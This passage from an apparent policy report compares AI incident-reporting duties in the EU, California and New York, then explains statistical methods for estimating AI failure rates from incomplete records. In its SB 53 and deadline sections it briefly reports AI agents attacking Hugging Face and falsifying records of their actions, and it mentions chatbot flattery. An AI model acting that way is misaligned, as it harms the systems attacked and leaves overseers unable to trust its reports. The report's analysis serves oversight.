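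| Shorter deadlines | 10 days for a death, 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | 10 days for a death, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 2 for critical infrastructure | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Who receives it | National authority, or the EU's AI Office for some systems | AI Office | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
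| What the public sees | No duty to publish | No duty to publish | Anonymised yearly summary from 2027 | Anonymised yearly summary from 2028 |
| Maximum fine | Set by member states | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Start date | 2 August 2026, but little effect before 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2025, with fines from 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

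The fine in the code's column is for breaching the Act, since the code is voluntary. For a developer with yearly sales of $20 billion, a 3% fine would be $600 million, or 600 times California's maximum for one violation. California can fine only developers with yearly revenue above $500 million, although smaller ones also have to report.

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act to postpone the rules that decide which systems are high-risk, but left Article 73 to take effect on 2 August 2026 (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The postponed rules start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and policing, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Until the rules for its system start, a provider can reasonably argue that it has no high-risk system to report on.

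Some of the authorities that should receive the reports are also not in place. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* found in July 2026 that only a limited number of member states, including Ireland and Italy, had told the Commission whom to contact. Providers of general-purpose models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply with the rules for those models.

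New York also amended its RAISE Act before it took effect. Governor Hochul signed the act in December 2025, and on 27 March 2026 she signed amendments that brought it closer to California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

### A chatbot that gives wrong medication advice

Suppose that in early 2028, when all four duties apply, a popular chatbot tells 5,000 people that they can safely take twice the real maximum dose of a painkiller. Most ignore the advice or come to no lasting harm, but on 10 March one goes to hospital with liver damage.

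Article 73 probably wouldn't require a report, because the Act's list of high-risk uses does not include general chatbots. The list does include systems that triage emergency patients, so a report might be required if a hospital had used the chatbot for that. A chatbot sold for medical purposes could count as a medical device and become high-risk in August 2028. But for medical devices, Article 73 requires reports only of breaches of fundamental rights, so the liver damage would fall under the separate reporting rules for devices.

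The code of practice does cover the case, because one person has suffered serious harm to their health. The developer has 15 days to report, starting when it learns that its model was involved. The patient's doctor may never ask where the dose came from, and the developer's log shows the bad advice but not what happened to the patient. If the developer first hears of the case from the patient's lawyer on 20 June, it has until 5 July to report, 117 days after the patient went to hospital. The code doesn't limit the time before the developer finds out, and if the lawyer never writes, the developer may never report the case.

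Neither American law would require a report, because the developer did not lose control of the model and the advice was not a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in property damage. It must also involve help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes control. Bad advice would therefore fall outside both laws even if it put 60 people in hospital.

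The AI Office would receive a report about one patient and would not have to publish it. The other 4,999 people might never learn that the advice they got was wrong. The public would probably hear about the case only if the patient sued or spoke to a journalist.

### What a threshold of serious harm misses

A developer that met all four duties in this example would report one failure in 5,000. The high threshold is practical because a regulator that asked for every wrong answer would receive millions of reports and could investigate very few. But a count of serious incidents is a poor measure of how often a chatbot is wrong, and small errors can together do more harm than one that puts somebody in hospital.

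The American threshold also misses large events in which nobody is hurt. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not cover the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, and that Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, calls this a mistake. The provision on models that deceive their developer comes closest, because some of the agents falsified records of their actions. But the deception must also show a materially higher catastrophic risk, and the developer is the first to judge whether it does. *California Sues OpenAI Over 81 Hidden AI Agent Incidents* (Mills, 2026) reports that the state sued in November under public nuisance and unfair competition law.

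The EU's code looks better suited to the attack because it sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches. But that deadline may not have applied, because the Act exempts research and testing on models before they reach the market. Lawyers disagree about whether that exemption covers what OpenAI's agents did.

### When the deadline starts

None of the four deadlines starts when the failure happens. Under SB 53 as passed, the 15 days run from discovery of the incident, although a California State Assembly analysis describes them as running from the incident itself, which would be much stricter.

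It would be unfair to punish a company for not reporting an incident it didn't know about. But if the law covers only known incidents, a developer can avoid reporting them by not looking. It would still comply with the law, while a developer that looked harder would have more incidents on file.

The reporting deadline in Article 73 starts when either the provider or the deployer becomes aware of the incident. A deployer is an organisation or professional that uses the system, such as a bank that scores loan applications. Including deployers helps because they may see harm that the provider can't. The Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI privately, so a home user's complaint doesn't start the deadline until it reaches the provider or a deployer.

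It can also be unclear when a company knows of an incident. OpenAI staff saw early signs of trouble in late May 2026, but the company did not connect its agents to the intrusion at Hugging Face until 20 July. If New York's 72-hour rule had applied, the report would have been due around the start of June counting from the early signs, or by 23 July counting from the date OpenAI made the connection. Because the rule refers to reasonable belief, a developer at least cannot wait until it is certain.

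A duty to monitor AI systems makes it harder for companies to remain unaware of failures. The AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to collect and review information about how their systems perform in use, and the Commission has until September 2027 to publish guidance on their monitoring plans. SB 53 is looser. It requires large developers to publish a plan that covers how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. The state can fine them for not following the plan, but each developer writes its own, and a vague plan is easy to follow.

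SB 53 also makes it harder for a developer to hide an incident it knows about, because the developer may not punish employees who work on these risks for telling the attorney general that it has broken the law. This protection does little to reveal incidents that a developer never looked for.

Investigating a failure can destroy the evidence, so Article 73 also requires a provider to tell the authorities before it investigates in a way that alters the system and could affect a later evaluation of the causes. If a chatbot developer retrained a faulty model as soon as it heard a complaint, for example, other people might be unable to reproduce the fault.

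### Who gets to read the reports

SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public-records law because publishing them "could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident". The Office of Emergency Services may share the reports with legislators, the governor and other agencies. Those copies may be redacted to protect trade secrets, according to CalMatters (2025).

This secrecy is hard to reconcile with the law's findings, which call for reporting that gives the government and the public timely and accurate information. The public will get a yearly summary that omits developers' names and covers only incidents the office has reviewed. The office must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review reports from the public.

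No authority seems to have published how many reports it has received under any of the four duties. The page for California's reporting portal, Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, explains how to file a report but gives no total. The first yearly summary is due in 2027 and could easily show few or no incidents. That would be weak evidence of safety, because even the attack on Hugging Face did not have to be reported. SB 53 also doesn't require developers to confirm that they had no incidents, although California now requires this of robotaxi companies.

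Confidential reports can still be useful. A regulator that receives similar reports from two developers can warn a third, and a developer may describe a security hole more frankly if attackers can't read the report. But outsiders can't tell whether the regulator acted on a report or which developers keep having the same problem. For now, the public depends on voluntary disclosures like the six described in CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior*.

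SB 53 already takes a less secretive approach to other documents. Developers may remove trade secrets and security details from the safety plans they publish, but they must generally describe and justify what they removed and keep the full version for five years. California could publish incident reports on the same terms, perhaps after a delay that gives developers time to fix any security hole. Publication would probably make some companies less frank in their reports.

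### A common format

Reports are easier to compare if they contain the same information. California asks for only four items: the date, the reasons the event qualifies as reportable, a short description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. New York asks for the same four, according to IRMI, which publishes guidance on risk and insurance. Neither state asks how many people were using the model, so officials can't calculate a failure rate from the reports alone.

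In 2025 the OECD published a voluntary common reporting framework with 29 criteria for describing an AI incident, including the harm and the system involved. The European Commission wants reporting under Article 73 to be consistent with it, according to *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025). If several countries used the same format, officials could more easily recognise when two reports describe the same failure and avoid counting it twice.

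The EU has two templates for reporting AI failures. The draft template for Article 73 does not cover general-purpose models with systemic risk, and the Commission issued a separate template for those in November 2025. A company that builds a high-risk system on its own model of this kind might have to report the same failure on both templates.

### Objections from industry

Companies complain that they can't tell which incidents they have to report. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) describes broad industry criticism of the AI Act's definition of a serious incident because many of its terms are vague or undefined. For example, a company may not know how indirect the link between its system and an injury can be for the injury to count. The Commission was supposed to settle such questions by August 2025. It published draft guidance in September 2025 but had not issued the final version by July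 2026, so the complaint is still fair. The delay in the high-risk rules gives the Commission time to finish before most companies need the guidance.

Hochul had a similar concern about the original RAISE Act, which she thought would "impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". Matching California's definitions solved part of the problem, but the two states still have different deadlines. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a law firm's summary, points out that this conflicts with the Trump administration's effort to replace a patchwork of state laws with a federal one. A developer could send the same report to both states within 72 hours, since both ask for the same information. California can also accept compliance with a federal rule that is at least as strict as its own.

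The paperwork seems light in the American states, where the initial report can be short and California lets developers amend it later. It is heavier under the EU's code, which calls for an update every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. A case that took six months to resolve would require about eight documents. Finding and investigating failures probably takes much more work than reporting them, but a careful developer would have to do most of that work anyway.

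Trade secrets are a better argument for redacting a report than for withholding all of it. A developer may have good reason to hide how its monitoring works or which prompt gets around a safeguard, but much less reason to hide the date of an incident, the type of harm or the number of people affected.

At least one developer supports stricter rules. In August 2026, a month after its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI said that SB 53 should "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). In *Trust but Verify*, a report on putting SB 53 into practice, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) also want California to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

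California's government proposes to expand incident reporting, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The announcement of 18 November gives no new reporting threshold, and the proposal would still need to become law. The state has already passed laws to create a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems and a register of AI auditors. These assessors and auditors could find failures that a developer had not looked for, but under the current SB 53 the developer would have to report only those that met the definition of a critical safety incident.

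## Estimating failure rates from incomplete reports

Most AI failures will go unreported under the new reporting laws, so overseers who want a failure rate have to estimate it. Epidemiologists and drug safety researchers have long worked with incomplete reports, and overseers can use five of their correction methods. Each method addresses a different gap in the reports and relies on an assumption that often fails for AI data.

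### Dividing by use

The simplest correction turns a count into a rate:

failure rate = recorded failures ÷ exposure

Suppose a chatbot has 30 recorded incidents in a year with 10 million conversations, then 45 in a year with 30 million. The count rises by half, while the rate falls from 3 per million conversations to 1.5. The lower rate shows a real improvement only if the same share of failures was recorded in both years. The incidents and the conversations must also cover the same system, place and period.

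Even estimates for self-driving cars, where companies report mileage, can fail the second condition. Abraham and colleagues divided 39 vehicle incidents in the AI Incident Database by 23.4 million autonomous miles reported to California, which gives 1.67 per million miles. They cautiously compare this with about 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles for human drivers. But the incidents include near misses and events in other states, and the mileage leaves out California's deployed robotaxis, both of which make the rate too high. The count also misses many minor collisions that never reach the press, which makes the rate too low, so the true rate could be higher or lower than the estimate.

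Estimating the rate of a rare harm requires a great deal of exposure. If a fleet drives 100 million miles without a death, its true death rate could still be as high as three per 100 million miles, at the usual 95% confidence level. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) notes that demonstrating a difference in severe outcomes takes hundreds of millions of miles, far more than most reporting schemes cover.

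Chatbot developers seldom publish how much people use their products. Mengesha and colleagues recommend combining partial sources in such cases, and asking experts for a plausible range if there are none. If that range spans more than a factor of 100, they advise giving no estimate. For their study of conversations about self-harm, they estimated the number of Americans using chatbots each week in roughly this way:

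US users of all chatbots ≈ ChatGPT's weekly users × US share of those users ÷ ChatGPT's share of chatbot web traffic

The estimate for January 2024 is 140 million × 18% ÷ 75%, or about 34 million. For December 2025, when ChatGPT had around 850 million weekly users and a smaller share of the traffic, it is 243 million. The method double-counts people who use two chatbots, and web traffic leaves out phone apps. As ChatGPT's share shrinks, the estimate also depends more on the assumption that other chatbots' users behave like ChatGPT's.

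An easily found proxy for use can also be nearly useless. For voice-cloning fraud, Mengesha and colleagues could estimate how many people might receive a scam call, but that number hardly changes from year to year. The number of people criminals actually target would be more informative, but nobody publishes it.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a report on insuring AI agents, compared an index of AI use with an index of incidents and found that use was rising substantially faster than incidents. The comparison used only three yearly data points, and the incident index mixed near misses with actual harm. The result agrees with the falling rate of harm that Mengesha and colleagues estimated, but it would look the same if people were reporting a smaller share of incidents.

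Dividing by use doesn't correct for uneven press attention either. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, warns that press-based databases over-represent large, English-speaking companies. The databases link OpenAI to more incidents than any company registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission except Alphabet, Google's parent. Dividing by the number of users adjusts for OpenAI's very large user base, but not for journalists' unusual interest in the company.

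### Allowing for late reports

Recent counts are too low because some reports have yet to arrive. If the usual delays are known, the correction is:

eventual reports ≈ reports so far ÷ share normally in by now

If 20 reports have come in about March's failures, and 40% of reports normally arrive by this point, the eventual total will be about 20 ÷ 0.40 = 50. Epidemiologists call this **nowcasting**. With so few reports, the estimate is rough. Even if the 40% is exactly right, chance alone gives a 95% interval of about 31 to 77.

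The method assumes that reports arrive as quickly as they used to. Suppose the operator has improved its monitoring, so the 20 reports received for March are already 80% of the total. The true total is 25, but the correction makes faster detection look like a surge in failures. Delays in AI reporting do change, as they did for deepfakes, and Abraham and colleagues list this as a problem their method has yet to solve.

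Slow reports make failures hard to count even when the delays are stable. In the raw data on vehicle incidents, about 95% of the delays were shorter than six months, but the curve that Abraham and colleagues fitted to the same data implies only 82%. If 20 reports have arrived about failures from six months ago, the estimated total is therefore 21 or 24, depending on which figure one uses. That difference is tolerable for one month's count, but it could create or hide a modest trend.

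### Comparing overlapping lists

Nowcasting accounts only for failures that somebody will eventually report. To estimate how many failures never reach any list, researchers can compare two lists, a method called **capture–recapture**. Ecologists developed it to count animals. They catch some fish, mark and release them, then count the marked ones in a second catch.

Suppose one database has 60 incidents of some type, another has 40, and 12 appear in both:

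total ≈ (60 × 40) ÷ 12 = 200

The second database contains 12 of the 60 incidents in the first, or 20%. If it also contains 20% of all incidents, its 40 entries imply a total of 200. The two databases together contain 88 different incidents, so 112 would be missing from both. Dividing each database's entries by the estimated total gives its capture rate, which is 30% for the first and 20% for the second. *Improving estimates of pertussis burden in Ontario, Canada 2010–2017*, a study of whooping cough, uses the same calculation for its sources.

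Estimating the total number of incidents from the overlap between two lists works only if being on one list doesn't change an incident's chance of being on the other. AI incident databases don't meet this condition because they draw on much of the same press coverage, so a widely covered incident will probably appear in both and an obscure one in neither. If lists of 40 and 60 incidents had 12 in common, the estimate would be 200. If shared sources raised the overlap to 30, the estimate would fall to 80, only 10 more than the number of incidents already listed.

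Imperfect matching, by contrast, raises the estimate. If researchers failed to match four of the 12 shared incidents, the estimate would rise to 300. This mistake is easy to make with AI databases. The OECD's monitor, for example, may split one incident into several entries when articles about it appear more than four days apart. When Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for chatbot incidents involving self-harm in 2025, they found 77 entries. After they removed duplicates and general articles, three individual cases remained.

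Wang and colleagues compared agent incidents in two catalogues and found 20 in one, 16 in the other, and six in both, which would give an estimated total of 53. One more match would lower the estimate to 46, and one fewer would raise it to 64. Since both catalogues rely heavily on the press, the figure is best read as a rough minimum for incidents that journalists might cover. It does not measure failures in private chats.

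More lists can help. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases*, a review, recommends at least three sources, because testing whether lists are independent requires an additional one. Researchers can also merge lists that depend on each other. In *Capture-recapture analysis of all-cause mortality data in Bohol, Philippines*, researchers combined two closely linked sets of official death records and compared the result with church records. Similarly, AI researchers could merge the press-based databases and compare them with, for example, insurance claims.

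Extra lists do not guarantee a usable answer, though. *Recapture or Precapture?* (Jones, Hickman and colleagues, 2014) examined estimates of how many people in England used heroin or crack cocaine. Drug treatment, arrest and probation records together contained 192,551 people. Four statistical models fitted the overlaps between these records perfectly, but their estimates of the total ranged from 288,000 to 927,000. The usual rule for choosing a model would have selected the one with the highest estimate, which experts considered impossible. Adding prison records raised the estimate to 1.6 million.

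Much of the difficulty came from referrals. A court may send someone who has been arrested to a treatment programme, so the second record is a consequence of the first. Jones and colleagues compare this to moving some fish from the first catch into the second. AI records have the same problem. NHTSA opened its investigation of Waymo vehicles around school buses after seeing press coverage, so even a regulator's files are not fully independent of the news.

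### Looking for unusual patterns

Drug regulators often know neither how many people took a drug nor what share of side effects doctors reported. They can still ask whether one side effect makes up an unusually large share of the reports about a drug. This is **disproportionality analysis**. Applied to AI, it might compare one chatbot with all the others:

| | Reports of the fault | All other reports |
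| --- | --- | --- |
| System of interest | 30 | 70 |
| All other systems | 100 | 900 |

The **reporting odds ratio** compares the two rows:

(30 ÷ 70) ÷ (100 ÷ 900) ≈ 3.9

The formula in *Drug-Associated Rhabdomyolysis in the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS)* (2025), a study of drugs linked to muscle breakdown, gives a 95% confidence interval of 2.4 to 6.2. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, and the fault deserves investigation. The study also required more than 100 reports of the side effect for each drug, a threshold this example would not meet. Few combinations of an AI system and a fault would meet it, since the whole AI Incident Database had only about 1,600 entries by mid-2026.

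The ratio's main advantage is that it cancels out a general tendency to report. If users of one chatbot complain twice as often about everything, both numbers in its row double and the ratio stays the same. The method assumes that no single fault attracts extra reports, but publicity can easily break that assumption. After a widely shared story about a chatbot giving dangerous medical advice, users will look for that fault.

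A ratio of 3.9 does not mean that the system fails 3.9 times as often, because the table does not account for how many people use the system. The ratio can also rise because a product improves. If the developer fixed half of the other problems and reports of them fell from 70 to 35, the ratio would double to 7.7, although the fault itself had not changed.

The choice of comparison also matters. A companion chatbot will naturally have a larger share of reports about emotional harm than a programming tool will. Comparing an AI medical device with "all others" in the adverse event reports would largely mean comparing it with the two products that dominate those reports.

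### Correcting an audit for the checker's mistakes

An audit avoids most of these problems because it doesn't wait for reports. But auditing at scale usually requires software, which flags some correct items and misses some faulty ones. With precision (the share of flags that are right) and recall (the share of errors that the checker finds), the correction is:

actual errors ≈ flagged items × precision ÷ recall

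Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*, measured the precision of an automated checker for research papers about AI. One copy of GPT-5 looked for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas and miscalculations, and a second removed flags it judged to be false alarms. They ran the checker on 2,500 papers from two leading conferences and a journal, then reviewed by hand all 316 flags in 60 of the papers. They confirmed 263 of the flags as real mistakes, a precision of 83.2%.

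Recall is harder to measure because nobody has a full list of a paper's real mistakes. The researchers therefore planted 90 errors in copies of five of their own papers, and the checker found 60% of them. The formula then gives:

316 × 0.832 ÷ 0.60 ≈ 438 errors

That is about 7.3 mistakes per paper, but the 60 papers were not typical, because the checker had flagged at least one potentially serious mistake in each. Over all 2,500 papers, it flagged an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper. Applying the same precision and recall gives about 6.5 actual mistakes per paper, most of them minor.

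The recall figure is the weakest part of the calculation. With 90 planted errors, sampling error alone means the true recall could be roughly 50% to 70%, which would put the total at 376 to 526 mistakes. Planted errors may also be easier to find than errors authors and reviewers overlooked. If the checker found only 40% of real mistakes, the 60 papers would contain about 658 mistakes. The study covers mistakes in papers on AI and does not show whether AI or people made them.

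Recall can also differ between types of error. The checker found 67% of the planted mathematical errors but 54% of the wrong cross-references. An audit of documents with a different mixture of errors would therefore need its own estimate of recall. It would also need its own estimate of precision, which falls when errors are rare, as İlter's audit of citations showed. When an audit measures only precision, as the *Lancet* audit of fabricated references did, researchers cannot adjust its count for errors that the software missed.

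### Using audits to interpret later counts

Auditing everything all the time would be expensive. Occasional audits of random samples can instead show what the ordinary records are worth, because an audit and a count from the same period give the capture rate:

capture rate = failures on record ÷ failures estimated by the audit

Suppose a company's chatbot handles a million conversations in January. Auditors read a random 2,000 and find ten serious errors, which implies 5,000 in the whole month. If the public record contains 50 of January's errors, the capture rate is 1%. In April the record contains 80, so the best estimate for April is 80 ÷ 0.01 = 8,000 errors.

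The April estimate assumes that the capture rate has not changed, so the audits have to be repeated. Suppose a second audit in July again finds ten errors in 2,000 conversations, and the record for July contains 100 errors. The capture rate has doubled to 2%, while the number of errors is the same as in January. At least part of the rise in April then probably came from better detection.

Ten errors are too few for a precise estimate. The 95% interval for January runs from about 2,400 errors to 9,200, and the April estimate could range from 3,800 to 14,700. Rarer failures need much larger samples. If one conversation in 100,000 goes seriously wrong, auditors would have to read about a million to find ten. They could reduce the work by reading many of the conversations that a filter marks as suspicious and a small random share of the rest, then weighting the results.

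Published documents are the easiest place to start because auditors need nobody's permission to check them. One audit has already produced such a capture rate, finding that publishers had acted on 1.6% of papers with fabricated references. A repeat audit could show whether publishers have improved, if it gave them the same amount of time to act. Only the developer has the logs of private conversations, so outside auditors would need the kind of access that OpenAI and Anthropic have given METR.

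### When the ability to notice errors changes

A capture rate can change without any change in reporting rules, because people and software become better or worse at noticing errors. This **detection drift** can raise or lower a count:

| | Actual errors | Noticed by people | Noticed by software | Errors on record |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First year | 1,000 | 10% | None | 100 |
| Later, with an automated checker | 1,000 | 10% | 10% of the rest | 190 |
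| Later, with less careful readers | 2,000 | 5% | None | 100 |

The checker nearly doubles the count of reported errors, although the actual number of errors hasn't changed. When readers are less careful, the count stays the same even though there are twice as many errors.

Automated checkers could quickly raise the number of published corrections. Bianchi and colleagues ran one on papers that had all passed peer review, and it flagged about 11,650 mistakes. If the publishers used it and corrected every confirmed mistake, a reader might take the jump in corrections as a sign that AI research had suddenly become careless.

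The researchers avoided this problem by using one checker for every year. They found that flagged mistakes in NeurIPS papers rose from 3.8 per paper in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025. Longer files could explain part of the increase, because the conference later required appendices in the main document, but the number also rose when they checked only the first ten pages. The trend still depends on the checker being equally accurate on old and new papers.

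There is less evidence for drift in the other direction. In *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) argue that AI systems can weaken the people and institutions that would have caught their errors. Users learn to check a tool less when it is usually right, and serious failures may be too rare for them to unlearn the habit. Kasneci and Kasneci use the term "calibration debt" for the growing gap between how much people rely on a system and how much they should. An organisation may also keep a human reviewer without giving that person the time or authority to question the system.

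The article is a perspective piece that cites experiments in which users accepted wrong AI recommendations, but it has no new data on how far detection has declined. The mechanism is plausible, but the size of its effect is unknown. Fabricated references are a small example of how tools for checking can become less reliable, because a careful reader may now find a Google Scholar entry for a paper that does not exist.

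Organisations could measure this drift by planting known errors in test documents every few months and recording how many their staff catch. They should test checking software the same way after each update, because a new version of the checker can change the error count as much as a new version of the system it checks.

### Collecting reports from users

All of these methods would work better with more reports from AI users. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* proposes a scheme in which an organisation pools users' reports about a system and commits in advance to acting on certain results. The organisation could be the developer, a customer such as a hospital, or an outsider such as a regulator.

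Pooling reports matters because one person's experience rarely proves much. Doctors first noticed heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination as a series of individual cases. Later analysis of VAERS, the US system for reports of vaccine side effects, helped show that the risk was concentrated in younger men. The American database of complaints about banks instead passes each complaint to the bank for a reply. Academics have found worrying trends in those complaints, but according to the paper, no enforcement action or law is known to have resulted from analysing them as a whole.

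Social media already pools complaints informally, but not very well. Posts about ChatGPT's flattery led OpenAI to withdraw an update. At about the same time, people on Reddit described relatives whose conversations with ChatGPT seemed to have fed severe delusions, but no comparable response followed. The delusions were harder to fix, as the paper acknowledges, but they were also harder to present in a funny screenshot.

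Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, supply a statistical test for such reports. It compares a group's share of the reports with its share of the users. Suppose a group makes up 20% of a bank's loan applicants but 35% of those who report unfair treatment, a ratio of 1.75. Its members may have suffered more harm, or they may simply be readier to report it. If *b* is the most by which their reports per harmful event could exceed the average, then:

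group's risk relative to the average ≥ 1.75 ÷ *b*

If the group over-reports by no more than 25%, its risk is at least 1.75 ÷ 1.25 = 1.4 times the average. If it could be up to twice as likely to report, the minimum falls to 0.875 times the average, and the reports no longer show that its risk is higher. We can't estimate *b* from the reports alone, so the conclusion depends on an outside estimate or an assumption.

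The test runs continuously as reports arrive and limits the number of false alarms. Dai and colleagues used it on real vaccine reports and mortgage data to identify groups already known to be at higher risk, with only a fraction of the data that had originally revealed the problem. Neither dataset involved a chatbot. The test also requires knowing what share of users belongs to each group, and chatbot developers often don't know their users' age or occupation.

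The method could work better when users can't tell which group their request belongs to. In August 2025, Anthropic sent 0.8% of requests for one Claude model to the wrong servers. If each complaint had included a record of the server involved, and the wrong servers had accounted for 4% of complaints, the ratio of their share of complaints to their share of requests would have been 5. Users didn't know which server had answered them, so they had no reason to over-report failures from the wrong servers. The same test could compare versions of a model.

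User reports have serious weaknesses, most of them acknowledged in the proposal. People can flood a system with false complaints, and many won't report a problem if the form is long or hard to find. The method would also catch flattery or a broken feature much more reliably than a wrong medicine dose that the user believed.

Choosing who runs the system also involves a trade-off. A developer knows how much each version is used and can fix a fault, but it can also ignore the results or keep them private. An outside group is freer to publish but lacks the usage figures the test needs, unless a regulator makes the developer supply them. It may also run out of money. The paper's example is UberCheats, a browser extension for auditing Uber that no longer exists.
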